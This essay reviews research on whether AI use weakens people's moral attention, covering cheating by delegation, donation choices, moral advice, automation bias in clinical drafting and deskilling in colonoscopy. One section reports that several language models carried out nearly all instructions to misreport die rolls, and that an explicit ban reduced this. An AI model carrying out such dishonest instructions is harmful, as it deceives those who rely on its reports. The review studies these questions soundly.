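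Part of their argument concerns goals. An AI assistant might offer customer-service workers bonus points for keeping a five-star rating. The rating is supposed to measure how well workers help people, but it stops being a good measure once it becomes the goal, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A worker focused on the rating may not ask whether an elderly caller understood the contract. This resembles the sanctions experiment, except that the incentive is a small reward rather than a small fine.

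Friedland, Balkin and Myrseth also apply the argument from lack of practice to employees who follow prompts instead of reflecting. They think people increasingly discount their own judgment in favour of what technology suggests. To counter this, they propose "ethical boosting", meaning interventions that get employees to stop and reflect instead of reacting.

They base the warning on their own research into nudging, so its extension to AI assistants is a prediction. The five-star scheme is also a hypothetical example. A loss of willingness to reflect might be temporary, since a worker who stopped reflecting because the software rewards speed might start again once the company drops the bonus points.

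### Could AI output make fading easier?

Any link between Tenbrunsel and Messick's enablers and AI output is a hypothesis, because they were not writing about AI. The link is easiest to imagine for euphemism. A night nurse might write "she's scared of going to her nephew's", and an AI system that drafts in a professional style might turn this into "patient expresses some reluctance regarding discharge destination". Staff also use euphemisms, as Ford's "condition" shows, so the software may make little difference. Researchers could test this by giving nurses the same plans in both wordings, including some harmless plans, and counting how many they query in each wording.

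The slippery slope could arise because people review many drafts that change only slightly over time. A nurse who approves sixty plans a week probably compares each one with the last few she saw. If every software update shortens the section on the patient's wishes by a sentence, no draft will look much worse than yesterday's, but after a year the section might be gone. Anyone who compared the first month's drafts with the latest would see the difference at once, but nobody on the ward has a reason to do that.

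People could misjudge what caused a flaw in a draft because the nurse who approved it did not write it. If the draft leaves out the patient's fear, she has only failed to add something, and people tend to excuse omissions. She may blame the software, while her manager, looking for a person at fault, may blame her. Neither may think to check what the hospital told the AI to include. Experiments in which people can cheat through an AI system test part of this idea.

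The limits of a person's viewpoint could matter most in private conversations with a chatbot. A man who asks a chatbot how to answer an angry message from his sister gives it only his side of the quarrel. The reply starts from his version but reads like a neutral outsider's advice, so he may become more confident that he sees the matter objectively. Tenbrunsel and Messick count that confidence as a form of self-deception. The chatbot could also ask him what his sister would say about the quarrel, which might help him see more than he did before.

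Gioia's experience suggests that AI could also affect whether people notice the ethical side of a decision by changing which evidence they see, even without any of the four enablers. Suppose Ford had used an AI system to sort the field reports. With access to the crash tests, it might have connected them with the fires before the first vote, when Gioia's office didn't know about the tests. But if it had ranked the reports by Gioia's own criteria, the number of incidents and a traceable cause, the Pinto would have come near the bottom. The photographs might have reached him as a line of text recording several deaths, or he might never have opened the file.

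## Do people act or judge differently when AI is involved?

Researchers have found in experiments that people sometimes cheat more, give less or pass on a hard choice when an AI is available. But the researchers nearly always told participants what was at stake, so they learned what people do about a moral problem once they know of it, and rarely whether anyone would have noticed it unprompted.

### Cheating through a machine

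*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating, most of which used a die. Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

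In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a simple computer program do it for them. Some of those who delegated wrote rules for what the program should report for each of the six numbers. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost the same.

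| What the participant did | Share who were honest | Share if they had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% | almost 0% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% | almost 0% |
| Chose example reports | about 50% | 33% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% | 14% |

The last column is simple arithmetic, not a finding of the paper. It shows why the 15 per cent needs careful interpretation, since only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, and someone who picked the middle as a sensible compromise counted as a partial cheat. But the scoring does not explain the whole drop, because the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the dial's labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

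These studies measured conduct. The instructions explained how reports affected pay, so nobody had to discover the chance to cheat.

### What a vague goal leaves unsaid

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how cheating affects people's view of themselves. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" means spelling out the lie. Someone who instead turns a dial towards profit states only a goal and leaves the program to work out how to reach it. She never has to picture a particular false report, and she can tell herself that she asked for a good result. If she avoids thinking about how the program will raise her profit, she may overlook the ethical side of the choice.

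However, a person who knew she was asking the program to misreport the rolls would have turned the dial in the same way. The program could not change the rolls, so it could raise her profit only by misreporting them. When a separate group saw the example reports, most people correctly predicted how a program trained on them would behave. In another experiment, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

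Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant whose written instructions told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". This suggests the same awareness, since people usually know what they are hinting at.

Vague instructions don't fully explain the drop in honesty. Honesty fell by 20 points even among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected, and it is hard to write a rule for lying without noticing the lie. The researchers had also expected more people to delegate when they could use the dial or the example reports, but about half delegated with each method. Vague instructions seem to have made cheating easier without attracting people who wanted cover for it. The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility at the end, which might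 have helped explain these results, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

### When the agent is a person

To test whether people cheat as readily through a human agent as through an AI one, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for each in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked for more of it from the AI.

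In a tax experiment, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that a 35 per cent tax would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and AI agents to declare slightly less, 82.9 per cent.

The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing could cost them money. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models behave. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions.

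A refusal can also make the person who gave the instruction reconsider it. An accountant who asks a junior colleague to make the quarter's results look better may realise what she has asked for only when the colleague hesitates. If an AI complies without objecting, she loses that reminder, even though her own moral attention is no worse than before. The experiments did not test this, because the people who gave the instructions had no chance to hear an objection and change their instructions.

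### Handing over a hard choice

In the die-roll task, people could make money by delegating. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, removed that motive by asking people to choose between two real donations that didn't affect their own pay. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could switch this to $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Before choosing, some could hand the decision to another participant and others to an AI. Those who did would never learn the outcome.

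In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to another person. In a second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. A follow-up ruled out that people delegated less to another person just to avoid burdening a stranger. Telling them that the other participant had already decided, and would have nothing more to do, made no significant difference.

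The people who delegated seem to have noticed the moral question. In the first experiment, 68 per cent of participants rated the situation as morally significant or very significant. That is weak evidence, because the researchers raised the subject and the figure includes people who did not delegate. In the second experiment, 41.0 per cent of those who found the choice very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8 per cent of those who found it very easy. This is stronger evidence, because someone who had missed the moral question would probably have found the choice easy.

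Responsibility seems to matter more. People who delegated scored 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale of how responsible they felt and wanted to be, and a further 0.24 points lower if they delegated to the AI. But this may be because people who dislike responsibility delegate more.

Hüholt and Szech also suspect that people talk themselves into trusting AI when they need a reason to use it. Their evidence is that participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, while participants who could delegate to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The difference is small, and participants may instead have reasoned that researchers would not let a bad AI hand out real donations.

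The reasons people gave for delegating also fit both readings. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, but only one of the 27 or so people who delegated to another participant said the same of that person. The people delegating knew almost nothing about either the AI or the other participant. Believing that the delegate will decide better is a respectable reason for avoiding an unpleasant choice, and it is easier to give when the delegate is a machine.

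In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave each participant $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could let ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this took much longer. The roughly 35 per cent who did gave significantly less than the others. People were more likely to involve ChatGPT if they cared more about others' interests, or if they thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility.

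This experiment measured generosity and attributed responsibility, but it also provides some evidence about whether people noticed a moral issue. Someone who saw no moral issue in keeping the money would have had little reason to spend extra time on a go-between. Curiosity about ChatGPT may have motivated some participants, but it would not explain why they gave less. The lower giving is also unlikely to be the result of selfish people choosing ChatGPT, since the less selfish participants were the most drawn to it.

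### Relativism and cut corners at work

Zhao, He and Guan (2026) report in *The ethical costs of artificial intelligence* that using AI at work encourages moral relativism, the belief that right and wrong depend on one's point of view. This belief in turn leads to more workplace deviance (breaking an organisation's norms) and more lenient judgments of other people's wrongdoing. Their evidence comes from two experiments and a three-wave survey, with employees in China and the United States. The effects were stronger among people for whom being moral was less central to their identity.

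*The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations*, by He, Ni and colleagues, links managing teams of people and AI to relativism and unethical behaviour among leaders. The two papers share authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Neither paper is about noticing wrongdoing. An employee can judge a colleague's padded expense claim leniently only if she knows about it. If relativism does spread in this way, it could make her less likely to object to padded claims without making her worse at spotting them. Because relativism is a general belief, the change might also last after she stops using the AI.

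In *The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace*, Hai, Long and colleagues surveyed 229 hotel and tourism employees in southern China twice a day for a working week, collecting 1,050 usable daily records. In mid-afternoon, employees reported how much their work had involved generative AI. At the end of the day, they reported how disconnected they felt from their work and whether they had cut corners or altered performance figures.

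Employees felt more disconnected on days when they worked with AI more than usual, and they cut more corners on days when they felt more disconnected. The researchers compared each employee with herself, so the result cannot be due to lazy people using more AI. But a busy day could have led the same employee both to use AI and to cut corners. The effect was also tiny: one extra point of AI involvement on a seven-point scale was associated, through feeling disconnected, with a 0.04-point increase in cutting corners. It was statistically significant only among employees whose jobs made heavy demands on their digital skills.

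Like other self-reports, the diary could record only what employees had noticed, so anyone who cut corners without realising it would have been counted as well-behaved.

### Following moral advice

An AI can also affect how people judge just by giving advice. In 2023 Krügel and colleagues gave participants ChatGPT's advice on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants tended to follow the advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

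Venerina and colleagues tested whether an AI could sway people as much as a group does. Their 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas. Some answered on a video call with six actors, who posed as participants and gave the answer people usually reject on most questions. Others heard the same answers from what they believed was an AI, but a researcher was playing recordings of a synthetic voice. The supposed AI had little influence when it only gave answers, but it swayed people about as much as the group did when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

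Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group condition, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with under 3 per cent in either AI condition. People went along with the group in public while keeping their own opinion. Those advised by the AI that gave reasons seem to have meant what they said, and one told an interviewer, "I felt that the authorship was mine". Venerina and colleagues suggest that such changes might last, but they didn't test people again later. They also had no answers from before the advice, so they could not show that anyone had changed their mind.

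*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a University of Regensburg dissertation, found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice across four studies. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly students, answered dilemmas with advice labelled as coming from "an AI" or "a moral expert", or with no advice. Advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to do so, but advice to choose the best overall outcome had little effect. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, so the study shows that the label made no difference, but not whether a real moral expert would have been more persuasive.

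The advice's influence was also modest. Participants chose the recommended option 54.8 per cent of the time when the advice was labelled as coming from AI and 54.1 per cent when it was labelled as coming from a human. Each dilemma had two options and Wolff varied the advice at random, so people who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. These rates are consistent with the advice deciding roughly one answer in ten.

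In the last study, people answered, received advice and answered again. They often changed their minds when the advice opposed their first answer, particularly on everyday dilemmas. Wolff argues that people use advice to save effort, and warns that this "moral offloading" could weaken their moral abilities through lack of practice. None of the four studies tested that prediction. A person who changes her mind after hearing a reason may also have learned something from it.

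Advice studies measure how people judge a moral dilemma, not whether they notice one, because participants read a description of who may die and what the options are. Outside the laboratory, people have to notice a dilemma before they can ask a chatbot about it, and the chatbot may flatter them, which the scripted recommendations in these studies did not do.

### Blaming a machine

People often react less strongly when a machine does something wrong. Hüholt and Szech cite studies in which people blamed an AI less than a human for the same moral violation, and punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome if they had delegated to a machine instead of a person. But the evidence is mixed. One experiment they cite found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams that included a machine. Wolff describes research on bail decisions in which people divided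 the blame almost equally between humans and AI.

People also treat machines worse than they treat other people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites research in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a human. The paper itself found that delegation can make people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. So delegation does not always make people behave worse, and the task makes a difference.

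Lower blame is not evidence that people fail to see a wrong. A patient's family might reasonably blame a discharge program less than a careless nurse, because a program cannot be careless in the same sense. They could still be appalled at what happened. To detect a loss of moral attention, researchers would have to ask people how bad the outcome was separately from who was to blame. Wolff describes a study that comes close to this, in which people who received dishonest advice judged the act about equally wrong whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

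### Reduced noticing, reduced responsibility or a convenient excuse?

Someone who behaves worse with an AI may not have noticed the moral problem. She may have noticed it but sincerely felt that the AI was partly responsible. Or she may have noticed it, wanted the benefit, and used the AI as an excuse, to herself or to other people.

These experiments give the least support to the idea that people notice moral problems less when AI is involved. People who wrote rules for lying knew what they were writing. Those who delegated the donation often found the choice difficult, and the employees who reported cutting corners knew they had done it. Hüholt and Szech also cite an experiment in which people failed to correct a machine's decision when it benefited them. Some may not have checked the decision, but people who had merely overlooked a problem would presumably have corrected it once they saw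 it.

Reduced responsibility is harder to separate from a convenient excuse, since an excuse works by making a person seem less responsible. If people are making excuses, they should apply a more lenient standard to themselves than to others. In a study by Dong and Bocian, which Hüholt and Szech summarise, people held AI more responsible for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. That looks like an excuse, and so does spending extra time to have ChatGPT make a stingy transfer. But Köbis and colleagues found that no more people used vague methods of instruction than explicit ones, even though the vague methods offered a better excuse. The drop in honesty among people who wrote rules fits reduced responsibility better, because their instructions were explicit but the program still did the reporting.

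On balance, these experiments suggest that people who behave worse with AI usually know that a moral question is involved, and that the AI makes it easier for them to live with their choice. But the experiments were unlikely to show people failing to notice a moral question, because a die roll with a known score, a tax that goes to the Red Cross and a choice between sick children all make the question obvious. A nurse reading a discharge plan has no such cue, since the plan doesn't mention that the 84-year-old woman is afraid of her nephew.

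The explanations could also apply to the same person at different times. A hotel manager might tell an AI to maximise bookings, suspect that it will pressure elderly callers, and decide not to ask. After a year of not asking, she may no longer think about whether it does. The experiments here lasted minutes, or a week for the diary study, so they could not have detected such a change.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If the manager feels less responsible, her employer could tell her that she will have to answer for what the AI says to callers. If she is using the AI as an excuse, the employer could make her specify which sales tactics it may use. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions, and always letting people do the task themselves. In their later studies, 74 per cent said they would rather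 do the task themselves next time. If the manager has not noticed the problem, a warning about responsibility would not show her what to look for.

Researchers could test whether people notice less when they delegate to AI by planting a problem and not mentioning it. One group of hotel managers might write booking scripts themselves, while another gives an AI a goal and has it write the scripts. Some customer records would show that the caller seemed confused about what she was buying. Afterwards the managers would list anything that worried them, then see the finished calls and have a chance to change the scripts. A manager who had missed the confusion would presumably be surprised and want to change the script, while one who had noticed it and carried on would be more likely to leave the script alone.

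## Do people who approve AI output still notice what is at stake?

When people use AI at work, it often produces a plan, a letter or a risk score that a person checks before making the final decision. Unlike the participants in the experiments on cheating and donating, this reviewer may see no sign that she is making a moral choice. If checking finished work makes her notice less, the effect may end with the review, but it could still harm the person affected by what she approves.

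### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it against other evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary invasive test. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Pilots can make this error when they rely on cockpit alerts instead of looking for information themselves.

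Commission errors can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

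The nurse in the discharge example could make either error. If the AI's plan stated that the 84-year-old was looking forward to living with her nephew, approving it would be a commission error, because the nurse has heard the patient ask twice to stay. But the false sentence would give the nurse something to disagree with, and may remind her of what she saw. If the plan only listed the nephew's address, nothing in it would be false, and the nurse would have to think of the patient's fear without a prompt. Failing to do so would be an omission error. Moral attention requires this kind of unprompted noticing, so a decline in it would show up mainly as omission errors.

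AI summaries give reviewers plenty of chances to overlook missing information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians provided 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. They could report only the gaps they noticed, so the summaries probably had more.

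### Drafted replies to patients

More than 100 American health systems use AI to help clinicians with messages from patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four with serious errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One overlooked a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

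For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and seven to nine sent the draft without changing a word. Only one physician corrected all four errors. At least four physicians therefore edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove that the reviewer noticed what mattered. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance.

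The sick child's case comes closest to a test of moral attention. Five of the 20 physicians looked past a plausible AI draft to the patient's symptoms and saw that the child was in danger. All 20 worked from AI drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many would have missed the same signs when writing their own replies.

An earlier study compared the same doctors with and without AI drafts. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated 100 scenarios, each with a question from a cancer patient. Six radiation oncologists wrote their own replies and later edited replies that GPT-4 had written. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the research, 7.1 per cent of GPT-4's replies could have put the patient at risk if left unedited, most often because they didn't tell the patient to seek help urgently.

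The doctors' edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies they had written unaided. They may have kept some of GPT-4's explanations because they found them useful. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the drafts, so trust in AI cannot fully explain the similarity. A colleague's drafts might have influenced them just as much, but few doctors have a colleague who will draft every reply.

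Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, observed nine eye surgeons in India answering 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch and edited AI drafts of others. When they could edit the text directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. They added new content to 14, and deleted or replaced text more often. One surgeon would have said to wait two weeks before washing one's hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

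A surgeon who wrote from scratch described constantly wondering, "Am I forgetting something?" Surgeons who edited described scanning long drafts and deciding what to cut. This difference could matter for moral attention, because asking what is missing may remind someone of a patient's worry, whereas someone checking a draft for mistakes considers only what it already says.

However, other surgeons who did not know how each answer had been written rated the edited drafts as more accurate and complete than the answers written from scratch, and rated fewer of them harmful (7 against 14). The drafts were also nearly four times as long as the surgeons' own answers, so the surgeons had less to add. But the questions were general, and the ratings could not show whether a surgeon had overlooked something about a particular patient. One participant said he would answer a question about swimming differently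 for a villager than for someone who uses a city pool.

A doctor often learns what is troubling a patient by asking another question. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study that used 146,000 real patient messages to compare AI drafts with what physicians would write. The drafts often left out follow-up questions. A reviewer has to think of the missing question herself, even though the draft looks complete.

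Clinicians don't accept drafts this readily in everyday practice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in early pilots used, on average, no more than 20 per cent of the drafts. In one pilot, they used only 2.6 per cent with little or no editing. In another, physicians spent more time reading messages when they had drafts, and examples showed that they kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance. These clinicians could ignore a draft and start with a blank page, whereas the simulation asked physicians to review every draft.

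The pilots used GPT-4, and clinicians may accept more drafts as the drafts improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5, while those from hospital-run systems based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39.

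Better drafts may make reviewers less watchful, because people tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable. Patients could still be safer overall. If 7 in 100 drafts are dangerous and reviewers miss 65 per cent of those, between four and five dangerous replies go out for every 100 drafts. If only 1 in 100 is dangerous and reviewers miss 90 per cent, the average is less than one. The same reasoning would apply to patients' fears and family troubles only if better models also left those out less often, which a rating of overall quality doesn't establish.

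### Call screeners who overrode the score

A study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova offers evidence that reviewers can stay alert. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case's risk from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, which let the researchers compare the screeners' decisions with the correct scores.

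Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose risk had been underestimated, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. After investigators visited, the agency offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15 per cent of the others. If screeners had relied on the score alone, they would have made omission errors in many of the underestimated cases, because the score understated how serious they were.

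The screeners resisted commission errors less well. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override the label. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with this label and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screeners could still check the original records, which had the correct version of the information the tool got wrong. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool gave them a number without an explanation, and the researchers suspect that a summary of the evidence might have discouraged screeners from looking at the records. An AI-drafted discharge plan is much more like such a summary than like a number.

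The screeners may also have been alert because they distrusted the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which screeners received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. It also cites a finding that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that screeners reduced this bias by overriding the tool. Reducing the bias was morally important, but it doesn't show that the screeners had noticed any unfairness. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023) describes them as relying on their understanding of each family's circumstances, which could have reduced the bias without anyone thinking about race.

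Screeners also know their job is to look for children in danger, but a nurse checking a discharge plan may think her job is to make sure the medication is right.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer can question a draft only if she is willing to withhold her approval. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested a similar willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to advice from an AI model. The researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

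In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
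| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when people had not asked for its advice. It also made people less accurate. Among unpaid participants, those without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly and those with AI answered 9.2 per cent, so some people with AI must have missed questions they would have got right without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

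Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who assumes that an AI knows more about films than she does has a reason to trust it. Some newer models also often got all but the hardest question right. The experiments show that an available answer can stop people from admitting uncertainty, but not that people would trust AI as much on a subject they knew well.

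In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people problems they could solve for themselves. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The researchers secretly varied whether the AI gave correct answers. Participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent, according to figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

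Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. It was more common among people who trusted AI more and people who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking. Like a nurse who has spent a week with her patient, these participants had everything they needed to find the mistake.

Rewards for accuracy helped a little in both sets of experiments. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment, which reminded people of the payment before every question, those with AI asked for its advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3). They answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly instead of 11, and said "I don't know" somewhat more often. The researchers conclude that AI had reduced people's willingness to hold back, not their ability. That would make the effect momentary,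 although none of these experiments tested people again after taking the AI away. In Shaw and Nave's studies, incentives reduced but did not eliminate the surrender to AI.

### When does checking seem worthwhile?

Workers describe making a similar choice about when to think hard. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in a range of professions, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had shifted from producing the work to checking it and fitting it to their needs.

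The survey cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People who dislike checking may decide to trust the AI to save themselves the trouble. The researchers also explained critical thinking to participants before asking about it, with examples such as checking the tone of an email. This may have led participants to remember doing more of it.

Lee and colleagues point out that a person who uses an AI's output unchanged may have considered it carefully and decided that it was good enough. The same applies to the studies of patient messages, so counting unedited drafts overstates how often people approve without thinking. Counting edited drafts likewise overstates how often they notice what matters.

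Respondents thought less critically about tasks they considered routine or low in stakes. This is a reasonable way to save effort when the stakes are obvious, but a reviewer has to notice a moral problem before she can know that the stakes are high. For example, a discharge plan for a patient who is recovering well looks routine. If she reads routine-looking plans less carefully, she will be least careful when a problem is well hidden.

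### From factual errors to moral ones

Nearly all of these studies tested whether people catch factual or medical errors, such as a misspelled drug name or a wrong answer to a puzzle. Applying the results to moral features as well requires several assumptions.

The reviewer would need access to the morally important information. The physicians in the simulation knew the child's symptoms, and the call screeners had the original records. A night nurse who has only the plan could miss the 84-year-old's fear without any loss of moral attention. The same could happen with the AI summaries that worry Ulrich and colleagues.

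To weaken moral attention, a plausible draft would also have to stop people from looking for problems that nobody had asked them about. In the film and puzzle experiments, the researchers posed a question and the AI answered it. A discharge plan covers tablets and transport, and a nurse might relax about those while still wondering how the patient feels. She might even have more time to do so. But a tidy plan could also make her think that somebody had already thought of everything. The case of the child with diabetic ketoacidosis is some evidence for this second possibility, because most of the physicians went along with a reply that was wrong about what the problem was.

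Moral features might also be easier or harder to notice than factual errors. A frightened patient can upset a nurse more than a misspelled drug name can, and Vance and Werner believe that people's attention is naturally drawn to such things. But a nurse can look up a drug she is unsure about, whereas no reference book will tell her if a patient's silence means anything, and her colleagues may tell her it is nothing.

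Incentives would also be harder to use. Marcoccia and colleagues could pay for accuracy because they knew the right answers, but a hospital has no list of the fears its nurses failed to notice. The hospital could hold nurses accountable for the plans they approve, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But nurses might then check most carefully what an auditor would check, such as doses and dates.

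One study in Hu and colleagues' review could be adapted into a more direct test. Researchers had GPT-4 draft replies to messages sent through the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other adult was writing on the patient's behalf, the model detected this in 76 per cent of messages. It disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The pediatricians who checked the drafts were looking for such disclosures. To test whether doctors notice them without being told to look, researchers could ask doctors simply to answer a mother's question about her daughter's headaches, when the daughter's record includes a confidential prescription for contraceptives. Half would start from a draft that mentions the prescription and half from a blank page. This would test for a commission error, in which the doctor approves a disclosure she can see in the draft.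 To test for an omission error, in which she misses something the draft leaves out, the mother's message could mention in passing that her daughter has stopped seeing her friends, and the draft could discuss only the headaches.

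## Do people notice less on their own after using AI?

A doctor who overlooks a symptom while editing an AI draft may still catch it when she writes the reply herself. To learn whether people notice less on their own after using AI, researchers have to test them without it. They have begun to do this with technical skills such as spotting growths in the bowel, solving fraction problems and finding errors in code. None of their studies tested whether people noticed a moral problem, so the results matter here only if moral attention behaves like these skills.

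### Colonoscopies on days without AI

Among the skills researchers have tested after people used AI, finding adenomas during a colonoscopy is the closest to moral attention. Adenomas are growths that can become cancerous, and the doctor looks for them by passing a camera through the patient's bowel. Most of what appears on the screen is healthy, and nobody tells the doctor where to look.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen and ran on some days but not others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged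 nearly 28 years' experience.

Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with the AI, they found one in 25.3 per cent, which was no better than before they had it.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. The doctors may have looked less carefully, or looked just as carefully but become worse at recognising what they saw.

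The doctors may also have been busier. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the centres introduced AI, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The drop in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for workload in the same way because it rose just as the AI came in.

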